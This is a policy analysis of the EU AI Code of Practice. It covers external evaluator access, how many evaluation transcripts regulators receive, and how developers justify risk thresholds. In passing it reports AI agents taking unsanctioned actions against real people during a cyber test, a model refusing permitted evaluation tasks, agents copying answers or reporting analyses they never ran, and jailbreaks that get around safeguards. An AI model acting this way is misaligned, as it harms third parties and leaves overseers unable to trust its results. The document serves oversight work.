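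Appendix 3.4 sets the standard for both groups. Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. As signs of this, the appendix lists a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method for the risk, and three years' work in a related field. The signatory must then provide:

- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its chain of thought, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards;
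- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past evaluation results;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including for re-runs.

Only the requirement on time includes a number. Samwald and colleagues wrote that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. They gave this as an example, so a shorter period does not automatically breach the Code.

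Some outside testers have had far less time. Charnock and colleagues found in Anthropic's documentation that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-government evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of the Code's example. This would have left little time to investigate a surprising result, and readers of the evaluators' findings should know that. The short period does not prove that the tests were poor, because experienced evaluators who already have their tests built can work faster than a team starting from nothing.

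### What counts as "appropriate" access

Charnock and colleagues argue that the Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Signatories can meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach, but the glossary lists no access rights for any of them.

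To fill the gap, the paper separates access into model access, information and time, and proposes three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching standard in the Code, in the paper's view | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
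| AL3 | White-box: full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Recital (a) of the chapter, read with the paper's mapping, suggests AL2 for most new models at the frontier. Under the recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the signatory can conclusively rule out the systemic risk by less advanced means. Prompts and outputs alone (AL1) may therefore not be enough, even though AL1 matches one of the three routes in the glossary.

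The requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation may raise the level of access further. Under Appendix 3.5, external evaluators conduct their tests "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. That standard lists fine-tuning as one method, but in the paper's scheme evaluators can do their own fine-tuning only with white-box access. Testers with black-box access would have to rely on the developer to fine-tune the model, or leave the method out. Appendix 3.4 also lists gradients, which show how small changes inside a model would alter its output, among the things testers may need. The paper places gradients at AL3, "more innovative", so its levels do not fit the text of the Code perfectly.

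Giving evaluators more access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. They conclude that developers can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, access logs, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, as companies in other industries do. Better access also makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overstate one. When access is limited, rate limits may prevent testers from running enough attempts for a statistically reliable result.

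AI Office staff need to know which version of the model the external evaluators tested, whether they could see its chain of thought, whether they could fine-tune it, and how many days they had. Staff learn almost nothing from the statement that "external evaluators had appropriate access."

### When outside testers must take part

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have the model tested by independent external evaluators as well as by their own teams. Signatories don't need external evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one adequately qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

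The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that ran such a call and then gave the evaluators 20 business days for testing would have to start about eight weeks before release, plus the time to agree a contract. A signatory that starts late can't properly rely on the second exception, so the dates of the search are worth including in the Model Report.

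Adequately qualified evaluators have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They have information security measures and have agreed to protect any confidential information they need to see. To count as independent, they must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or in their management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

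Under Measure 7.4, if at least one external evaluator took part, the signatory must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office and attach "any available reports", as far as confidentiality allows and while leaving the evaluators in control of publication. If none took part, the signatory must justify relying on one of the exceptions.

The wording leaves two gaps. First, an evaluator may not have written a report that the signatory can share. The signatory should probably still include the evaluator's results under Measure 7.3(1)(e), because they come from model evaluations the Code requires, but the AI Office might not get the evaluator's own interpretation of them.

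The other gap concerns models that outside experts tested for some risks but not others. Appendix 3.5 refers to evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk", which suggests that each risk needs an external evaluator or a valid exception. But Measure 7.4, read literally, requires a justification only when no external evaluator took part. A signatory could have an outside firm test cyber offence, leave CBRN risk to its own staff and not explain why. Officials could still use the description of access under Measure 7.3(1)(g) to spot the omission and ask about it.

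The Code is more precise about testing after release. Measure 3.5 (distinct from Appendix 3.5) requires signatories to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if available, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. "Similarly safe or safer" models are exempt. A signatory may delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. Appendix 3.5 sets no equivalent limit for tests before release, so the evaluator's contract largely determines when those findings become public.

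### How the AI Office plans to judge evaluators

A signatory currently makes the first judgment about whether its evaluators are qualified and independent, but the AI Office has started to develop its own view. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the standards that outside evaluators should meet when developers engage them under the Code. The call excluded the separate requirements for the AI Act's scientific panel and for experts the Commission may appoint to run its own evaluations.

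At the online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants gave positive feedback and raised questions and concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026 with a report on the workshop. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested ways to score financial and management independence.

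The financial independence criterion is difficult to apply because the glossary doesn't make clear whether a fee for the evaluation itself creates "financial dependence", or whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would still qualify. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and potential conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has suggested some limits for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, states that these evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings or do other significant business with the developer. These conditions would permit an ordinary fee.

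A scoring system would make the exceptions in Appendix 3.5 harder to misuse. A signatory that claimed it could find no qualified evaluator would have to explain why organisations with good scores were unsuitable, and one that chose a weak evaluator would have to defend the choice. Under Recital (i), signatories should interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act. It is unclear whether a workshop report counts as guidance, since the Commission presents it as the Office's current views, which may change. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office has already asked about independent external evaluations as part of enforcement, in its information requests of August 2026.

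### Evaluators inside the company

The *Call for participants* from the European Commission's AI Office, dated 27 November 2026, invites proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". In this more intensive form of outside testing, qualified independent evaluators spend an extended period with a developer and have employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents.

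Supporters of embedded evaluators argue that ordinary external tests come too late and cover too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the most serious loss-of-control risks may arise earlier, when the developer is already using the model internally, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness as a limitation of these tests. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but that doesn't weaken its argument about timing.

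GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, an example cited in the Commission's call, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Two of its eight authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, helped draft the Code as vice-chairs. Appendix 3.5 requires nothing like these assessments or reports, and a signatory can meet it by having outsiders test the model before release.

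On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed its first agreements of this kind, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter writer Zvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, several times the Code's 20 business days, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

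The AI Office's questions for the January workshop include what access embedded evaluators should have, on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should be free to publish what access they were refused as well as what they were given. Measure 7.3(1)(g) covers only the access that the signatory "provided", so a signatory that refused an evaluator's request to fine-tune the model could accurately describe the access it gave without mentioning the request.

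## What can the AI Office learn from five random samples?

Most of what a signatory reports about its evaluations is its own description of them. Measure 7.3(1)(f) also requires it to hand over some of the raw material, so that AI Office staff can see what the testers asked the model and what it did. The measure, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, has three parts:

- The signatory must provide "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation".
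- If particular trajectories "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk", the signatory must provide those too.
- If the AI Office later asks, the signatory must provide a "sufficiently large number" of random samples from an evaluation.

The stated purpose of the samples is to help AI Office staff interpret the results independently and understand the systemic risks. A sample might be a few lines long for a multiple-choice test, or a trajectory of several hundred messages for an agent task. Five samples are enough to show how hard the tasks were, how the testers worded the prompts and what a typical attempt looked like, but they are much less useful for finding occasional problems.

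### What outputs reveal that scores hide

In October 2025, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* described a review of 6,390 transcripts (another word for trajectories) from nine models that had each attempted 71 cyber tasks ten times. One model, labelled B4, barely engaged with the task in about 30% of its attempts. About 95% of its messages in those attempts were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered as its answer. AISI called this a serious fault and concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted.

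Other problems were harder to see. Some models stopped after a first attempt and either declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. Two models rarely used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

Some faults raise scores instead. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) examines widely used tests of AI agents for faults. The table combines its examples with AISI's.

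| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | B4 submitted apologies as answers | Too low |
| Software fault | Commands timed out, or an outside service failed | Too low |
| Grading error | The answer key said "blue", so "light blue" was marked wrong | Too low |
| Shortcut | A model found the human-written fix for a software bug and copied it | Too high |
| Lucky guess | A model reported a statistical result as "<0.05" without doing the analysis | Too high |

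For a safety decision, the faults that lower scores are usually the more worrying ones, because they can make a dangerous model look harmless.

These faults are common enough to matter. Human graders working with Mohl and colleagues reviewed one random set of 298 transcripts and found 32 clear cases (11%) in which the model had access to information that could give away the answer. Some of these cases did not change the outcome of the task.

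A single fault can also invalidate a whole set of results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, found only after the runs were finished that the scaffolding supplied with one benchmark included real examples from the test, and dropped that scaffolding from its analysis. All five samples would probably have contained the leaked examples, but a reader would have had to recognise them as test questions. AI Office staff therefore need to know how a test is supposed to work before they can spot some of its faults. Even the graders in the study by Mohl and colleagues, who could consult the benchmarks' code and documentation, often disagreed about what counted as a fault.

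### How often five samples miss a fault

If a share p of an evaluation's outputs shows a fault, the chance that five random samples all miss it is (1 − p)^5. The table also shows how many samples a reader needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty output. The last column is based on the assumption that readers notice only 80% of the faults in the samples they read, as in Mohl and colleagues' calculation.

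| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that five samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Samples needed if readers notice 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 373 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 | 74 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 | 36 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 | 18 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 | 11 |

Five samples would probably have exposed B4's refusals. The refusals occurred in 30% of its attempts, so five random samples had an 83% chance of including at least one. But if none of the five samples shows a fault, a reader can rule out only fault rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence.

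The table assumes that the evaluation has many more than five outputs. In a very small evaluation, the AI Office can learn far more from five samples. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Five random samples from those ten would miss all three successes only about 8% of the time.

### Ten runs out of 122

Some rare events matter more than the average result. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found such actions in 10 runs. It investigated and found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

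AISI isn't a signatory and had no duty to send samples to the AI Office. But suppose a developer had run the same evaluation and drawn five of the 122 runs at random. The chance that all five came from the 112 unaffected runs is

(112 × 111 × 110 × 109 × 108)/(122 × 121 × 120 × 119 × 118) ≈ 65%.

The five random samples in the Model Report would therefore, about two times in three, contain no sign of what had happened. The developer would have to supply 31 runs to give the reader a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

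### Do the other two duties cover rare events?

On a reasonable reading, the five samples are only a minimum, and the measure's other two parts exist to cover rare events. Unsanctioned actions against real people would almost certainly inform the understanding of loss-of-control risk, so a signatory that knew about the ten runs would have to provide the relevant trajectories regardless of which samples were drawn.

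However, a signatory can hand over only the trajectories it has noticed. AISI's security team discovered the incident because general network monitoring flagged unusual traffic, not because anyone was reading the agents' outputs. Staff reviewed all the runs only after that, using automated scanning and expert analysis. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. A developer with less monitoring, or one that tested its model without internet access, might not have had this alert.

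The Code encourages signatories to inspect trajectories and requires them to fund the search for bugs and refusals, but it doesn't set a number or share of trajectories that someone must read.

The AI Office has the right to ask for more samples, but its staff may see no reason to do so if the first five look normal. The measure doesn't require them to give a reason, so they could routinely request at least 59 samples from any evaluation that is central to the signatory's case for release. That would give them a 95% chance of receiving at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of outputs.

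Reading all 59 transcripts could mean reading more than half a million words, since many of those in AISI's 2025 review ran to more than 10,000 words each. Staff could use AI models to scan the transcripts first. Mohl and colleagues tested such scanners, each based on a single AI model, and found that the scanners caught between 17% and 93% of the faults that human graders had identified, depending on the model and the type of fault. They calculate that a scanner that catches only half of all faults must find none in about 120 transcripts before anyone can confidently rule out a fault rate of 5%. They also recommend that people check whatever the scanner flags.

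The AI Office also can't receive outputs that a signatory has deleted. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep the detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years, but it doesn't mention the raw outputs. Without them, a signatory might have to rerun the evaluation, and the rerun might not reproduce a rare event.

### What the measure leaves undefined

The number of samples a developer must provide to the AI Office depends on what counts as one evaluation. The glossary calls a model evaluation "a systemic risk assessment technique", which doesn't show where one evaluation ends and the next begins. Suppose the developer runs the fictional test of 40 cyber tasks, with ten attempts at each, on three versions of the model in two settings. That makes 2,400 attempts. If the developer counts everything as one evaluation, it must provide five samples. If it counts each combination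 of version and setting as a separate evaluation, it must provide 30, and if it counts each task separately, it must provide 200.

AISI described its 122 runs as "a single evaluation", although they covered seven models and two simulated networks. Treating each model's runs as a separate evaluation would have improved the odds of detection. Nine of the ten affected runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and five random samples from those 43 would miss all nine only about 29% of the time. A Model Report usually covers one model, so 29% may be the more realistic figure for a developer.

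The signatory provides the samples, and the measure doesn't say how the signatory must select them or whether anyone can check. A signatory could draw several sets of five and submit the one that looked best. If 20% of outputs show a fault, one random set has a 33% chance of containing no faults, but a signatory that draws three sets has a 70% chance of getting at least one such set. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all attempts and choosing five numbers itself.

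**Five random samples will miss most tasks and may miss every success.** In the fictional test, they would cover at most five of the 40 tasks. With a success rate of 30%, there is about a 17% chance that all five would be failures, and the reader then couldn't check whether the model's successes were genuine. Failures are just as important, because refusals and software faults tend to show up in them. AISI's reviewers began with failed attempts from ten different tasks for this kind of reason. A signatory could sort its outputs by task and outcome, then draw at random within each group. The sample would still be random, but the measure doesn't require this method.

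The phrase "each relevant model evaluation" seems broad enough to cover evaluations by independent external evaluators. But a signatory needs the evaluators' permission to store material from those evaluations, so it may have no samples to give the AI Office unless it got that permission in advance.

The measure doesn't specify whether samples must include the model's chain of thought, which developers often hide from users. Its examples of samples are "completions, generations, and/or trajectories". Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.4 do mention the chain of thought, so a signatory could argue that its absence here was deliberate. The AI Office could answer that the chain of thought is part of the model's output, and that staff need it to interpret the results independently.

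In AISI's 2025 review, more than 75% of the messages from one reasoning model, B5, contained no visible commentary. Without the hidden reasoning, a sample from such a model would consist mostly of commands and the computer's output, and a reader would often have to guess why the model had changed course or given up.

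## How must the developer interpret the results?

A score alone does not show whether a model is safe enough to release. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 30% of its attempts, the signatory still has to work out who might misuse that ability, how much harm they could cause and how much harm would be too much. Several measures of the Code together require the signatory to explain this reasoning.

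| Step | What the signatory must do | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | Describe how the risk might lead to harm (Measure 2.2) | No separate entry |
| Risk modelling | Set out the pathways from the model to the harm (3.3) | A description of the results (7.3(1)(c)) |
| Estimate | Estimate the probability and severity of harm (3.4) | The estimate, within a justified description of the risk (7.3(1)(d)) |
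| Risk tier | Apply the systemic risk tiers to the model (4.1) | A detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable (7.2(1)) |
| Safety margin | Allow for error and change (4.1) | Details of the margin (7.2(1)) |
| Decision | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable (4.2) | How the signatory made the decision, and whether outside input informed it (7.2(3)) |

The scenarios have no entry of their own, although every later step depends on them. Risk modelling must build on these scenarios, so AI Office staff can reasonably expect the description of the risk modelling results to include them.

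### From a score to an estimate of harm

Suppose a signatory's scenario is that criminals use its model to break into hospital networks they could not breach without it. The signatory assumes that the criminals make 500 attempts a year, that 10% of hospitals are as weakly defended as the test network, and that each breach costs EUR 2 million. It also assumes that the model succeeds in 30% of attempts against weak networks, as it did in the test, and never succeeds against the others. The result is 500 × 10% × 30% = 15 breaches a year, or EUR 30 million in damage.

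| Share of hospitals with weak defences | No safeguards | Safeguards that stop 80% of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | EUR 30 million | EUR 6 million |
| 40% | EUR 120 million | EUR 24 million |

The test score is the same in all four cases, but the highest estimate is 20 times the lowest. A reader who knows the score but not the assumptions can't tell which case applies.

Point (b) of Measure 7.3(1) requires the signatory to explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. In the example, this covers the number of criminals who would use the model, but it's not clear that it covers the state of hospital defences, which is an assumption about the victims. Point (c) requires the results of the risk modelling but doesn't mention the calculation behind them. AI Office staff could argue that the general duty to report any information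 relevant to understanding the results covers both the hospital assumption and the calculation, but that is an inference from the text.

Point (d) requires the developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". The phrase presumably means the model without effective safeguards, as in the middle column of the table, though the text doesn't say so. The comparison shows how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

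Measure 3.4 does not require any of these figures. A signatory may express its estimate as a probability distribution, a range of damage in euros, or a qualitative score, for which the measure gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples. The Code defines neither word, so one signatory could describe all four cases in the table as "moderate" and another could use the same word for something quite different.

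It is reasonable to allow verbal estimates of risk, because nobody has a record of past loss-of-control disasters from which to calculate a rate, and a figure such as 0.3% could suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But verbal estimates are hard to combine. One example concerns misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public assessment of the risks from its models, calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the remaining risk is 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is about 2.3%, more than seven times as high. A signatory that uses such words could remove much of the ambiguity by stating a range for each.

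### Systemic risk tiers and the safety margin

The signatory describes its tiers in its Safety and Security Framework. Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities. The definitions may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For risks other than the four specified ones, the signatory may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

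Because tiers don't have to include risk estimates, a signatory may decide that its model is below a tier based on capability alone. It must still consider the estimate of harm in its final judgment, but the Code doesn't say how much weight to give it. The signatory must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and there is no set method for combining the separate risks.

A signatory can still release a model that reaches a tier if the safeguards for that tier make the risk acceptable. The Framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards each tier calls for.

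The safety margin must account for uncertainty about the sources of risk (such as later gains in capability), the assessment itself (such as under-elicitation or the accuracy of similar past assessments), and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Suppose the next tier starts at a score of 45% and the model scores 30%. In the past, better scaffolding has added up to 10 points to the signatory's scores after release, and the signatory expects further training to add 8 points in the next six months. The model could then reach 48%, so the signatory should treat it as having reached the tier.

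The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, but Measure 7.2(1) requires "details" of it. This suggests that writing something like "we applied an appropriate safety margin" is not enough.

### A trial with two defensible readings

People can disagree about what the result of even a careful experiment means. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests).

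The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the researchers added an unplanned analysis that combined evidence from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any positive effect. Using the same statistical model, they estimated that AI help makes success on the core sequence of three tasks only 1.32 times as likely, whereas multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would suggest almost triple the success rate.

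A signatory could reasonably read the trial as evidence that the models gave novices little help. The planned comparison found no benefit, about 95% of people with AI help failed to complete the sequence, and both intervals suggest that an effect of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, steps the trial left out.

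It would be equally reasonable to conclude that the trial can't rule out a dangerous amount of help. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI help also got further, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more experienced users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial also took place in mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

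The choice between these readings depends partly on where the signatory sets the tier and how it applies its margin. The table shows what would follow if a signatory defined a tier as the point where a model multiplies a novice's chance of success by a given factor.

| Tier starts at | Planned analysis: central estimate (0.79) | Unplanned analysis: central estimate (1.42) | Either analysis: upper limit (2.62) |
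|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | Not reached | Reached | Reached |
| 2 times | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| 3 times | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

For a tier of 2 times, the signatory's decision depends entirely on whether it uses the central estimate or the upper limit. To judge that decision, AI Office staff would need to know:

- the tier as a number, and which figure the signatory compared with it;
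- which analysis the signatory had planned before it saw the data;
- how large an effect the trial could reliably detect;
- how the participants and models in the trial differ from the attackers and the model in the scenario.

The comparison with the tier arguably belongs in the justification and the details of the margin under Measure 7.2(1). The other items seem to fall under the general duty to provide information relevant to understanding the results, but the Code doesn't list any of them as required. A signatory could report only the planned analysis and write that its trial "found no significant uplift". That statement would be accurate but would omit most of what a reader needs to choose between the two interpretations.

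### When the decision depends on safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, and the signatory must test them too. Appendix 3.3 requires broader and deeper testing the more the release decision depends on the safeguards. A signatory whose model can barely help with a weapon needs less evidence about its filters than one whose model could guide a novice through most of the work.

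The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, where a user words requests to get around the safeguards, or fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Ordinary tests can be misleading because attackers adapt. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt has an independent chance of success, someone who rephrases a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. But a complex attack may need dozens of useful answers, so one success might not achieve much. The signatory therefore needs to test both how often the filter blocks single requests and whether attackers can complete a whole harmful task.

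Under Appendix 3.3, the signatory must also consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

A filter that performs well in tests protects no one if the developer has not switched it on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for exchanges with contractors for 11 months, which the company disclosed in its August Risk Report. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. A signatory that discovers such a gap should probably widen its next safety margin, since the margin has to reflect the accuracy of past assessments.

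Appendix 3.3 includes tests of safeguards in the model evaluations, so their relevant results belong in the Model Report under Measure 7.3(1)(e). Measure 7.3(2) separately requires a description of all the safeguards and their limitations. A signatory that listed its filters but gave no results from attacks on them would not meet both requirements.

### When the justification would no longer hold

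Measure 7.2(2) requires the signatory to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. The occurrence of any of them is a ground for updating the Model Report under Measure 7.6. A condition is useful if someone can check it, such as "an outside team raises the model's score above 45% with new scaffolding". It would be hard to tell when a condition such as "the risk landscape changes materially" had been met.

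These conditions matter more for AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes the risks of an AI system or model stay relatively stable over time, and that this assumption becomes unreliable when a system can act and adapt on its own. For example, a justification based on tests with three tools might not hold once customers connect the model to thirty.

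Developers also change their own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic wanted to block fewer harmless requests by mistake, and it continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so the figure does not mean that the model became 85% less safe. But a signatory whose justification relied on the stricter filter would have to show that the argument still held with the looser one. If a deliberate change like this requires an update, the signatory must complete the update, and the full risk assessment behind it, before the change reaches the market.

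### How Anthropic argued for one threshold and against the next

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, is a recent public example of a developer's reasoning about thresholds, though it is not a Model Report. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1, which relates to making known kinds of weapons, and CB-2, which relates to making novel ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

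The conclusion about CB-1 is the easier one to defend, because if Anthropic is wrong, it has applied safeguards that the model didn't need. But treating the threshold as reached makes the case for release depend on those safeguards, which are the same expanded protections Anthropic uses for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

A mistake about CB-2 would be more dangerous. Anthropic's argument about Opus 5.5 relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, that model and Fable 5.1 are two configurations of one model, and Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 because of its weaknesses. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations and did not improve on "several of the weaknesses we considered disqualifying". In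 its view, these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise.

The argument is sound if the remaining weaknesses would stop someone from developing a novel weapon, and if attackers could not compensate for them with better scaffolding or their own knowledge. To check this, a reader would need a list of the weaknesses, the evidence for each, and the level of performance that would count as overcoming it. The word "several" also makes it unclear whether Opus 5.5 improved on any of the others.

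Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, discusses a similar comparison that Anthropic made for an earlier model. He accepts the reasoning provided Anthropic has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. The condition matters because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the new model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. A budget that paid for 10 attempts would now pay for 16. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from 65% to 81%.

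Comparisons with the previous model can also hide gradual change. If five successive models each scored 3 points more than the last, every step would look modest, but the fifth model would be 12 points above the first. A measurable tier helps prevent this, as long as the signatory reports how far the model is from both the tier and the previous model.

On the automation of AI research, Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. A quantitative claim like this is easier to check than a list of weaknesses, although someone still has to decide how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic may need such measures because its tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", as Zvi complained about Opus 5. When models score close to the maximum on a test, it can no longer show how much further their abilities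 extend.

The card also gives an example of a safety margin. Because of the model's cyber capabilities, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce how many harmless requests its classifiers block. Measure 7.2(1) would require a Model Report to give details of that margin, such as what the wider setting blocks and how Anthropic will decide when to narrow it.

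### Can a signatory set the threshold after the test?

**The Code does not expressly require signatories to fix their thresholds before they test a model.** They must confirm the Framework, including its tiers, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that they have a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Developers often know during training that a model will qualify, so the first deadline may well fall before the final tests. But signatories may update the Framework later, and nothing in the Code prevents them from changing a tier after seeing a test score.

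A developer can have good reasons for a change. After their trial had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They explained that participants had received too little material to reach the original amount. They made the change before anyone on the analysis team knew which participants had used AI, so readers can see that they did not choose the new figure to favour one group.

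According to its August Risk Report, Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research since the previous report. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy containing its thresholds at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

Measure 1.3 of the Code provides a partial check by requiring each Framework update to include a changelog with the date of the change and an explanation of how and why the signatory made it. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of its confirmation. AI Office staff could compare the changelog date with the dates of the tests, but they might have to ask for the test dates because the Model Report isn't required to include them.

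### Contrary evidence and internal disagreement

The Model Report must include test results that suggest a higher risk if they are relevant to understanding the risk, because Measure 7.3(1)(e) covers "all results" that meet this condition. The Code doesn't require the signatory to discuss them in its justification, so the signatory could report such a result deep in the results and base its argument for release on the others. The measure does not say that a "detailed justification" must address the strongest evidence against it, though a reader might infer this and AI Office staff could reasonably demand it.

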